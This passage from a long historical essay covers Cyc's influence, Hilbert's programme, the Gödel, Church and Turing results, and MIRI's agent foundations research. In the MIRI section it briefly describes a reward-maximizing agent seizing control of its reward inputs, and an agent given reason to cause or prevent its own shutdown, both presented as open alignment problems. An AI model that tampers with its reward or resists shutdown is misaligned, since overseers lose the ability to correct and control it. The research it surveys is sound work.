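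It is less clear that the web would look very different without Guha. Several groups were working on formats for web data in the mid-1990s, and Guha and Bray mention four earlier proposals, one of them Guha's own. The web would probably have had some general format for such data by about 2000 anyway. Guha and colleagues remark that describing things by networks of typed relationships was a well-known idea in the 1970s, and they find it surprising that the web took so long to adopt it.

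OWL, the most elaborate of the W3C's languages for ontologies, owes Cyc still less. It rests mainly on description logics, a family of logics descended from KL-ONE, a system of the late 1970s. The designers of these logics limited what they could express so that computers could reason in them reliably, which was nearly the opposite of Lenat's choice. Schema.org's designers were sceptical of using description logics and rule systems before there was a need for them.

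Microformats, a rival to schema.org that webmasters could add to ordinary pages to mark up such things as contact details and calendar entries, grew mostly out of existing internet standards. In 2015, microformats and Facebook's Open Graph each appeared on about as many sites as schema.org, but on fewer than half as many pages and with much smaller vocabularies. Meusel et al. (2015) link the wide use of schema.org's kind of markup to the backing of the big search engines, and Guha and colleagues also attribute much of schema.org's success to the search engines and to publishing tools such as WordPress. Webmasters would have adopted almost any tolerable vocabulary that improved how their pages were listed on Google.

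By 2011, the search engines already had a strong reason to agree on a vocabulary, because the existing ones were confusing webmasters. If Guha had never worked on Cyc, they would probably still have produced one within a few years, though it might have been worse and led webmasters to make more mistakes. Cyc deserves part of the credit for any gain in quality and for the vocabulary arriving a few years sooner, but Guha's own talent and his later experience at Apple and Netscape also contributed.

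Liu's harsh verdict on the spin-offs is compatible with this because it covers the projects that Cycorp ran or supplied. Guha had left by the time he developed Cyc's most successful descendants, and none of his work after 1994 was among those projects.

### The case for Cyc

Lenat never accepted that the project had failed, and some people outside Cycorp shared at least part of his outlook. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, fully agrees that a useful AI needs a lot of knowledge of the world built into it, but disagrees with Lenat about how to encode and use that knowledge. Language models have made the premise they shared more plausible, since they contain a great deal of knowledge, though not as axioms that a person could read.

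In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus argued that language models and Cyc could make up for each other's weaknesses. Language models often produced fluent mistakes and could not reliably justify their answers, while Cyc could show each step of its reasoning but had trouble understanding English. They proposed that, as in the hybrids with ASP, the language model would translate English into a formal language, in this case CycL, and Cyc would do the reasoning.

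Liu finds a contradiction in this. Lenat had argued for decades that translation requires common sense, such as knowing that a pen with sheep in it is not for writing. A language model that can turn English into CycL must therefore have much of the common sense that Cyc was supposed to supply. The remaining use for Cyc is to check the model's conclusions and show how they follow, which could be valuable in a hospital or a bank. But a small set of carefully chosen rules about medicine or finance might serve that purpose as well as Cyc's 30 million assertions about the world.

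## From Hilbert's programme to the theory of computation

David Hilbert presented his programme in three talks in Hamburg in the summer of 1921. Within ten years, Kurt Gödel had proved a theorem that, on the usual reading, makes its central aim impossible. After that, Hilbert could not defend his programme the way Lenat always could defend Cyc, by replying that it needed more knowledge and time. Work on another of Hilbert's questions then produced the theory of computation.

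### What Hilbert wanted

Around 1900 mathematicians began to find contradictions in set theory. The best known is Bertrand Russell's, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer blamed methods that treat infinite collections as finished objects, and wanted to give up a good deal of mathematics. Hilbert wanted to keep that mathematics and show that it was free of contradictions.

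Hilbert planned to write all of mathematics as formulas, with fixed axioms and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. He then hoped to prove that the axioms could never lead to a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. He also wanted a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given formula was provable. Logicians still call the task of finding this procedure by its German name, the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem.

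A consistency proof would be worthless if it used the methods under suspicion, so Hilbert allowed only what he called finitary methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, the basic objects of finitary reasoning are rows of strokes, such as 11 and 111. Anyone can see that 11 followed by 111 gives the same row as 111 followed by 11. For a given prime p, we may say that there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1, because this abbreviates a finite list of possibilities. We may not treat the whole series of numbers as a completed whole. These methods suit questions of consistency because a formal proof is a finite row of symbols. The claim that a system is consistent means that whatever row somebody writes down, it will not be a proof of 0 = 1.

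In 1928 Hilbert told a congress in Bologna that his collaborators Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had proved the consistency of number theory, and that the proof for analysis lacked only one elementary theorem. In a lecture in Königsberg in 1930, he said that there were no unsolvable problems.

### How Gödel's theorems block the consistency proof

Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in the same city in the same year. Take any consistent formal system T that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and has a mechanical test for whether something is a proof. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

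1. Give every formula and every proof in T a code number. "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is now a statement about numbers, and we can write it in T.
2. Construct a formula G that is true exactly if there is no proof of G in T.
3. Suppose we could prove G in T. We could then check that proof inside T, and so also prove in T that G has a proof. That contradicts G. So if T is consistent, G has no proof in T, which means that G is true. This is the first theorem.
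4. The reasoning in step 3 is elementary enough to carry out inside T. We can therefore prove in T that if T is consistent, then G.
5. If we could also prove in T that T is consistent, we could put the two together and prove G, which step 3 rules out. So nobody can prove the consistency of T within T. This is the second theorem.
6. T already includes the finitary methods. Anyone with a finitary proof that T is consistent could rewrite it as a proof in T, which step 5 rules out.

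After hearing Gödel's announcement, von Neumann soon proved the second theorem independently, but Gödel already had it. Von Neumann would therefore have proved the theorem in 1930 or 1931 even if Gödel had not. Hilbert's programme deserves no less credit for this, since von Neumann had been working on it too. He also found a counterexample to the method behind Ackermann's consistency proof.

Only step 6 is open to much dispute, because Hilbert never stated exactly which methods are finitary. In 1931 Gödel allowed that some finitary methods might not be expressible in the systems he had studied. But since about 1934, nearly everyone has accepted that all the methods Hilbert's group had used up to then can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. A system for all of mathematics includes Peano arithmetic, so the aim of proving consistency fails in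 its original form.

### What counts as a procedure

The decision problem was still open. Even if some truths have no proof in T, there might be a mechanical test of whether a given formula has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* describes how much people expected of such a test. Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann called it a philosophers' stone and imagined mathematicians handing the work of proving theorems to labourers. Others hoped it did not exist, including the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who thought it would put mathematicians out of work. By the early 1930s logicians had found procedures for several restricted classes of formulas. Von Neumann had suspected in the 1920s that no general procedure existed, but admitted that nobody had any idea how to prove this.

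We can show that a procedure exists by writing one down, since other people will recognize it as a procedure. But we need an exact definition of a procedure to show that none exists, because we have to rule out every possible one, including those nobody has thought of.

The American logician Alonzo Church based his definition on the lambda calculus, a notation for functions. He had invented it as part of a new logical foundation for mathematics, which his former students Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser proved inconsistent in 1935. His definition was a by-product of a second failed formalization. In *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, Church (1936) took two pages to extend his results to Hilbert's problem and show that it has no solution.

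Alan Turing, who was 23 and had learned about the problem from Max Newman's lectures at Cambridge, reached the same conclusion independently. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from what a person does when calculating on squared paper. She uses a finite number of different symbols, since with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. She takes in only a few at a time, as nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Her next step depends on the symbols she is looking at and her state of mind, and she needs only finitely many such states. She could stop after any step, leave herself a note and continue later, so everything the calculation requires of her state of mind can be written down.

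Turing replaced this person with a machine that has a tape divided into squares, a scanner that looks at one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. One of his first examples prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a gap after each:

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
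| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

He then turned such tables into numbers. The first row becomes 3133253117. Here 31 stands for state 1, 3 for a blank square, 32 for printing 0, 5 for moving right and 311 for state 2, and 7 marks the end of the row. The whole table becomes a single number of 47 digits. One machine can therefore have another machine's table on its tape. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine and prints the digits that machine would print.

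Most textbooks now prove the limits of such machines with the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually halt. Suppose a program H could always do this. We use H to write another program, q. When we give q the text of a program p, it runs H to check whether p would halt if given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, q loops forever, and if H outputs no, q halts. Now we give q its own text. If q halts, then H outputs yes, so q loops forever. If q does not halt, then H outputs no, so q halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. Putnam later used the same technique against Carnap.

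Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, note that this argument is not in Turing's paper, where the machines are supposed to run forever. Turing proved first that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will print digits forever, and then that no machine can determine whether a given machine will ever print a 0. Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the printing problem and the halting problem are easy to translate into each other.

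The decision problem is also unsolvable. Given a machine's table, we can write a logical formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A procedure for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore solve the printing problem, which no machine can solve.

This rules out every procedure only if Turing's machines can do whatever a person can do by following rules. Nobody can prove that, because the idea of what a person can do by following rules is informal, and Turing admitted that his arguments for it were ultimately appeals to intuition. Better evidence is that three definitions from 1931 to 1936, one of them Turing's, turned out to describe exactly the same functions. Kleene lists them in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*.

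Church and Turing proved the same result in the same year, so neither was indispensable to it. As with Gödel and von Neumann, though, we can infer little from this about what would have happened without Hilbert, because Church and Turing were both answering his question. Gödel's 1931 theorem already implied the answer, but nobody pointed this out until Davis did in the 1960s. Even if someone had noticed earlier, logicians would have needed a definition of "procedure" to state what the theorem implied.

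### What computers owe to Turing's paper

A modern computer keeps its programs in the same memory as its data, much as Turing's universal machine keeps both on one tape. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, argue that the computer came from Turing's idea, mainly by way of von Neumann. Von Neumann knew Turing at Princeton in the late 1930s, and in 1945 he wrote the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", the design that inspired the first generation of modern computers. The physicist Stanley Frankel recalled that von Neumann urged him to study Turing's 1936 paper in about 1943 or 1944, and credited Turing with the fundamental conception. Julian Bigelow, von Neumann's chief engineer on a later machine, called the universal machine "the germinal idea". Turing also designed a computer, the ACE, in 1945, and two years later he described such computers as practical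 versions of his universal machine.

The historian Thomas Haigh rejects this account in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014). He objects that much of Copeland's evidence consists of recollections from many years later. He also argues that the First Draft would have been the same if Turing had never written his paper, except possibly for its circuit notation, which von Neumann took from two authors who cited Turing. The First Draft describes a memory with numbered locations and instructions that refer to them. Turing's machine has neither, and has to move along its tape one square at a time. In Haigh's view, the success of the late 1940s projects depended mainly on whether their engineers could get large, fast memories to work.

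Several people also built computers without Turing's help. Konrad Zuse had a working program-controlled machine in Germany in 1941. Daylight reports in *Turing's Influence on Programming* that Zuse did not at first know of Turing's work. Copeland and Proudfoot themselves mention that Newman showed Turing's paper to Tommy Flowers while Flowers was building Colossus, the British codebreaking computer, but that Flowers did not take up the idea of storing the program.

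In a 2020 article in Communications of the ACM, Haigh and Mark Priestley described the text of three lectures by von Neumann, which they date to the second half of 1945. The lectures show that he understood the universal machine well and found it "simple and neat". But he warned that the comparison with real computers fails because nobody can wait forever for an answer. Haigh and Priestley find no mention of Turing in von Neumann's detailed design work of 1945 and 1946, or in his letters asking for support for new computers, where a proof that one machine can do everything would have helped his case. They conclude that von Neumann did not think the universal machine was useful for design.

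His silence is not quite complete. In a 1946 report, von Neumann, Arthur Burks and Herman Goldstine wrote that formal logic easily shows that suitable instruction codes exist, and Burks later confirmed to Copeland and Proudfoot's satisfaction that this referred to the universal machine. They went on to call practical matters, such as simple equipment and speed, decisive. That division of credit seems about right. Turing's paper may have made von Neumann more confident that one fairly simple machine would be enough, but engineers would have built computers at around the same time without it.

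Haigh's thought experiment removes only one paper. Removing all of Hilbert's programme would also change the training of several people who built computers. Von Neumann had worked on its consistency proofs in the 1920s. Haigh grants that von Neumann brought a concern with logic and a liking for minimal, general-purpose mechanisms to the EDVAC, but adds that he did not need to learn these from Turing. The ENIAC, the EDVAC's American predecessor, used almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, while its immediate successors handled harder problems with one or two thousand. Newman founded the laboratory in Manchester where the first stored-program electronic computer ran in June 1948, and manufacturers sold more than 400 of one small computer based on Turing's ACE. The programme may therefore have influenced hardware more through people than through theorems. The extent of that influence is hard to judge,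 because von Neumann would have been a formidable designer with almost any training, and historians still disagree about how many of the First Draft's ideas came from the ENIAC's engineers.

Computer science's debt to the 1936 paper is much clearer. Haigh explains that in the 1950s, people who wanted to make computing a separate academic subject needed theory that belonged to neither engineering nor applied mathematics, and took a large part of it from Turing. Daylight adds that the universal machine helped lay the foundations of automatic programming, the search for ways to make computers do some of the tedious work of programming, and that the halting problem helped researchers see its limits. Researchers could have used Church's definition, which is equivalent, but Turing's looked much more like a computer. The lag from 1921 was about 35 years.

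### Proof theory after Gödel

Other logicians went on trying to prove consistency with somewhat stronger methods. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent. He gave each proof a rank and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another one of lower rank. Whole numbers are not enough for these ranks, so Gentzen used ordinals, which continue the count past the infinite: 0, 1, 2, …, then ω, ω + 1, …, ω², …, ω^ω, and on through ever taller towers of ω. The first ordinal beyond all these towers is ε₀. Any descending series of ordinals below ε₀ stops after finitely many steps, so there can be no proof of a contradiction. We cannot prove in Peano arithmetic that every such series stops, as we would expect from Gödel's theorem.

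Gentzen considered this principle indisputable. It would probably not reassure someone who seriously doubted arithmetic, but it gave logicians a way to measure how much a theory assumes. They have since worked out similar ordinals for many stronger systems.

In the 1950s the logician Georg Kreisel proposed using proof theory to get more information out of proofs that nobody doubted. This work is now called proof mining. Often a proof shows that there are only finitely many things of some kind without showing how many. Klaus Roth proved a famous theorem of this sort in 1955. Take an irrational number that solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as the cube root of 2, and call it α. For any ε above zero, only finitely many fractions p/q in lowest terms satisfy

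|α − p/q| < 1/q^(2 + ε)

In 1989 Horst Luckhardt analysed two proofs of Roth's theorem and extracted a new bound on the number of such fractions. As ε shrinks, the bound known since the 1950s grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε, whereas Luckhardt's grows only about as fast as a power of 1/ε. Enrico Bombieri and Alfred van der Poorten found a similar bound at about the same time using ordinary number theory, so the improvement would probably have been made without proof mining.

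Parts of Hilbert's own aim also survived. Reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson developed, studies which axioms a theorem needs. One of its standard systems, WKL₀, allows some reasoning about infinite objects and is strong enough to prove the Hahn–Banach theorem, an important tool in analysis. If we can prove in WKL₀ that for every number x there is a number y with some property that we can check by calculation, we can also prove it in primitive recursive arithmetic, which many philosophers regard as finitary. For this part of mathematics, that is almost exactly the guarantee Hilbert wanted. Zach (2005), in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, judges that the programme failed as originally conceived but had many partial successes.

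The plan to write mathematics as formulas was even more successful. In about 1940 Newman wrote to Turing that he could hardly see the point of the whole formal apparatus if it was not to find proofs that a machine could check. Mathematicians now produce such proofs for major theorems. The decision problem has also been solved for some classes of formulas. For example, the SAT solvers that answer set programming borrowed from decide formulas of propositional logic.

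A few philosophers deny that Gödel refuted even the consistency aim. Michael Detlefsen argues that the formula in Gödel's second theorem is only one way of expressing consistency, and that other formulas expressing it are provable. For example, we could count a derivation as a proof only if no earlier derivation contradicts it. We could then easily show that no two proofs contradict each other. But we would not know that an ordinary derivation was a proof in this sense unless we already knew that the system was consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Hilbert would have accepted such definitions, and it is hard to see how they would have reassured Brouwer.

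The decision problem left no such dispute, which sets Hilbert's programme apart from the other three. Nobody could prove that a machine with common sense was impossible, because McCarthy and Lenat had no exact definition of common sense. Putnam proved a theorem against Carnap, but Carnap could reply that he had never accepted Putnam's conditions. Hilbert and Ackermann asked whether there is a procedure that determines, for every formula of a particular calculus, whether it is valid. The only inexact term in that question was "procedure", and once Church and Turing had defined it, they could prove that no such procedure exists.

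## Agent foundations research on AI alignment

Gödel's second theorem came up again in the 2010s, when a few researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, asked how an AI system could trust a more capable successor that reasons the way it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. According to a strategy update by MIRI (2024), agent foundations became a main focus in 2013.

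### A theory to come before the machines

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that tests alone can't justify trust in a very capable system. One of their examples was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this design.

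Soares and Fallenstein wanted people to know what problem a system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. Explaining why the system should work has to wait until it exists, but they thought work on defining the problem could start at once. They compared this to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an ideal machine would play, by tracing every possible continuation and working backwards from the results. No computer can trace them all, but the description shows what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to produce a similar description for general intelligence.

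Agent foundations researchers promised theory that would make a safe AI easier to design and check, not the safe AI itself. They insisted that in this field the theory had to come before the AI systems were built, and they accepted that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant.

### The problems

The agenda's first problem is that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and other things in that world can alter it. In Solomonoff's method, and in the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's extension of it, the agent stands outside the world and only exchanges signals with it. Soares and Fallenstein asked which possible worlds could contain a given agent, and how to measure how well it does there. They also pointed out that Hutter's agent tries to maximize a reward that arrives through its inputs, so a clever agent of this kind would do best by seizing control of those inputs.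 But a goal about the world itself is hard to state. If we ask for as much diamond as possible and define diamond by its arrangement of atoms, the system needs some way to find atoms in whatever theory of physics it ends up with.

Another difficulty, in decision theory, is working out what else would be different if a program's output were different. Suppose two programs play a game once. If both cooperate they get £2 each, and if both defect they get £1 each. If only one defects, it gets £3 and the other gets nothing. Standard causal reasoning holds the other program's choice fixed and recommends defecting, because defecting pays £1 more whatever that choice is. But if the programs are exact copies, they will make the same choice, so they will get £2 each if they cooperate and £1 each if they defect. A better theory would have to account for this, and also cover a copy in another programming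 language or a program that makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time.

The agenda also covered how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics, which led to logical induction, and how a system can trust its successors. Suppose a system is about to hand over to a more capable one that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The first system can't check every future action, because it would have to know in advance everything its successor will do. It needs a general reason to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle. It states that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every P would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1. (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is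 0 = 1.) The first system can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

The rest of the agenda was about mistakes and values. One small problem was to specify preferences that would make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein called an agent that cooperates with correction "corrigible", and admitted that nobody had defined this exactly.

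### Logical induction

The laws of probability require anyone who uses them to know all of mathematics already. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit. But a real reasoner may know exactly how to calculate the digit and not have had time to do it. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950.

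In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner considers the sentence 75 per cent likely to be true. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a slow process publishes theorems. For example, on day n it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

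Traders buy and sell at the market's prices. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 11, she has risked $5 by then, and after that she gains 50 cents a day at no further risk. Garrabrant and colleagues say such a trader exploits the market.

A trader can also exploit a market through sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" has a proof, but neither A nor B does. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. At least one of the sentences is true, so together the shares are worth at least $10.

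For the exact definition, let Dₙ be the sentences published by day n, and let a world W be any way of marking all sentences true or false that fits Dₙ and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let Tᵢ be what the trader buys, sells and pays on day i. She exploits the market if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W fits Dₙ }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In words, the most she could ever turn out to have lost is bounded, and the most she could turn out to have gained is not.

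A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The criterion covers only efficient traders because some possible traders know all of mathematics, and a reasoner would have to know it too to set prices that none of them could exploit. This is a weaker version of Ramsey and de Finetti's rule against bets that are certain to lose money.

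#### Why such prices exist

Some sentences cause problems for any scheme of this kind. One example is a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true and worth $1, so traders should buy it. At 60 cents it is false and worthless, so they should sell. If a trader can switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, that trader will want to either buy or sell at every price.

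Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring that a trader's orders change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm merges a growing list of traders into one, and each day looks for prices at which this combined trader has no trade worth making. In his lecture slides *Logical Induction*, Critch (2016) says the search is guaranteed to succeed by the fixed-point theorem of Brouwer, the same mathematician Hilbert hoped to answer.

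#### The far digits of π

Many properties follow from the criterion, most of them for a similar reason. If the prices did not reflect a pattern that an efficient method can find, some trader would make a fortune from it.

On each day n, traders can start betting that a particular digit of π is a 7. The digit's position is given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that by n = 4 nobody could compute the digit. If each new claim is priced at 15 cents, a trader who sells one share of each pays out $1 about one time in ten and makes an average of 5 cents a share. Her possible losses must stay bounded, so she has to limit how many unsettled bets she holds at once, but over unlimited time her gains have no limit. If the price is 5 cents, a trader who buys makes the same average profit. The prices of new claims must therefore approach 10 cents. Each claim's price later moves to $1 or zero,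 when its digit becomes known.

This assumes that a tenth of these digits are sevens and that no efficient method can predict where they fall. If sevens were more common on even days, some trader would exploit the pattern and the prices would adjust. Carnap's rule would also settle near a tenth if given the digits of π in order, but it could never learn the even-day pattern.

A logical inductor can also learn that a program always gives an answer below 10, long before it could run the program on the relevant inputs. Its probabilities obey all the usual laws in the limit. It leaves some doubt about sentences that the axioms do not settle, so it can learn about them from further evidence. Given enough time, it does at least as well as Solomonoff's uncomputable method. It has accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, and it trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones.

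Good calibration is harder to guarantee. Suppose one claim depends on whether a distant digit of π is even, the next 10 claims all depend on a second digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. The right probability for each claim is 50 per cent. But if a block of a billion claims all turn out true, anyone who gave that probability looks badly wrong, and after the next block they may look wrong in the other direction. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the proportion of true claims among those priced at about 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80 per cent.

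#### Why nobody can use the algorithm

*Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Each day, the algorithm must consider more traders and find prices that account for all of them at once. It also does not choose actions or decide which questions deserve more thought.

No cleverer program could fully remove the problem of speed, because a logical inductor must be slower than the traders it guards against. If it were as fast as they are, a trader could run the same program and find the price of a sentence that is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. The trader would then know whether the sentence was true and make at least 50 cents a share. This is a new form of Putnam's argument against Carnap. Logical inductors avoid this problem because any trader who tries this takes too long to count as efficient. An inductor that guarded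 only against faster traders, such as those that finish in time proportional to n², could itself be faster, but it would miss more patterns.

The guarantees also apply only in the long run. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices for the first billion days are replaced with nonsense. A safety engineer would want to know whether to trust a particular program's beliefs on a particular day, and cannot learn this from the criterion.

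Supporters can reply that the algorithm matters mainly because it proves that the criterion can be met. Before 2016, researchers had only lists of properties that a good reasoner should have, and nobody knew whether one method could have them all. One promising earlier proposal, by Hutter and others, turned out to have no computable approximation. Supporters can also compare the algorithm to Shannon's full search of chess, which mattered although no machine could carry it out. But chess programmers could cut that search short after a few moves and still get a decent game, and the 2016 paper offers no similar practical approximation of logical induction.

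### Programs that prove they will cooperate

Löb's theorem makes it hard for a system to trust its successor, but it also makes it possible for two programs to trust each other. Soares and Fallenstein report a 2014 result by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four others about programs that can read each other's code before playing the £2 and £1 game.

A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a single changed comma would ruin the arrangement. It could simulate its opponent to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes. Bárász and his co-authors considered a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Let P be the statement that two such programs both cooperate with each other. Then:

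1. If P has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each will then cooperate, so P is true.
3. These two steps are themselves provable, so we can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The programs find it and cooperate.

The two programs need not have the same code. Neither can be tricked, because it is impossible to prove that a program will cooperate if it is going to defect. The argument assumes that the programs can search proofs of any length. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists this result and its consequences for cooperation.

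### How MIRI judged its own progress

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to new, more engineering-heavy research, much of which it kept secret. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares, by then the executive director, as writing that this project had "largely failed". He was referring to the attempt to find a basis for AI that did not rely on the usual way of training neural networks, though people sometimes take his comment as a verdict on agent foundations. The same document names two pieces of agent foundations work as the most interesting that MIRI had published that year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between an agent and its world as something we choose when we describe a situation. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which covers reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

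In January 2024 MIRI wrote that the world's understanding of how to align smarter-than-human systems was vastly below what was likely to be necessary, and that not much progress had been made, "including at MIRI". It now put policy and public communication first. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development. The agent foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI praised its "stellar work" but said that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected this type of research to yield significant results soon enough. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, team member Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By December MIRI (2024) described progress as far too slow to prevent disaster.

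MIRI had little reason to understate its own success, so its admission that progress was slow deserves weight. The admission is weaker evidence that agent foundations was less promising than other approaches, because MIRI was almost as pessimistic about the rest of the field. Its judgement also depended on how much time it thought was left. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. Someone who expected forty years could have seen the same results and continued the research. One reader of the January update objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many with similar assumptions, and that conceptual progress often looks impossible until it suddenly happens, as with Einstein and special relativity.

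### Who continues the work

Members of the former team planned to continue as independent researchers. Kosoy leads a separate group, CoRAL, whose work includes developing infra-Bayesianism. ALTER (2026), an Israeli non-profit that gives CoRAL some administrative support, reports that the group has funding until about the end of 2027 from Open Philanthropy and two British public bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

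The field remains small. Iliad, which organizes conferences on the mathematics of alignment, planned its third agent foundations meeting for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University, with about 35 places. The programme included logical induction and decision theory. A broader event that August, ILIAD, was for 150 to 200 people and included agent foundations as one of several topics.

Public funding for theoretical work on alignment has also grown. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million programme that received more than 800 applications and supports work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. But this doesn't show that agent foundations has spread. One of the three projects it features applies the economics of incentives and information to AI, using tools that economists developed without MIRI's help.

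### What other people have used

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the logical induction paper, appeared in the proceedings of a conference on rationality and knowledge. Publication in a respected venue shows that referees thought a paper sound, but not that anybody used it. Work in which people outside MIRI built on its results is better evidence of use.

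The clearest indirect payoff is in game theory. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld, who did not work at MIRI, responded directly to the 2014 result by publishing a simpler alternative to the programs that search for proofs, one that is far easier to run. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say one in ten. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates outright, which at that probability takes ten steps on average. All the others then copy it. Against a program that always defects, it loses out only one time in ten. MIRI deserves limited credit, though, because economists and computer scientists had studied games between programs that read each other's code for years before 2014.

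In 2023 Oesterheld also published a theory of choice modelled on logical induction, with Demski and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. In place of traders it has hypotheses, each of which pairs recommended actions with promised rewards. A rational agent keeps testing the hypotheses and follows those whose promised rewards arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that logical induction lacked any account of decisions, and the new theory fills that gap, though not the others they listed. Two of the three authors came from outside MIRI. The theory is no more ready for practical use than logical induction is.

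MIRI's main product in philosophy is functional decision theory. On this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. An agent should therefore cooperate with an exact copy of itself. The theory added a new position to a debate about such cases that philosophers had been having since Robert Nozick published a famous example in 1969. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein defended it in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, and other philosophers have criticized it.

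The contribution to causal inference is more recent and less tested. In 2021 Garrabrant proposed a way to infer which of two things came first. Suppose a sender transmits a 1 nine times out of ten and a 0 otherwise, and noise on the line flips one digit in ten at random. Standard methods based on causal diagrams can detect from the sent and received digits alone that the two are related, but not which came first. Garrabrant's method also considers whether the two digits differ. Whether they differ is independent of the digit sent but not of the digit received, which suggests that the sent digit came first. University researchers have since joined Garrabrant in developing the theory. But statisticians already had other methods that infer the direction of cause from the independence of noise, and the researchers' collaboration with Garrabrant is weak evidence that their field has adopted the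 idea.

#### The study of trained models

Today's AI systems are neural networks that learn from examples, and nobody builds them from the axioms of a decision theory. Agent foundations has still influenced how people study them, mainly by supplying concepts.

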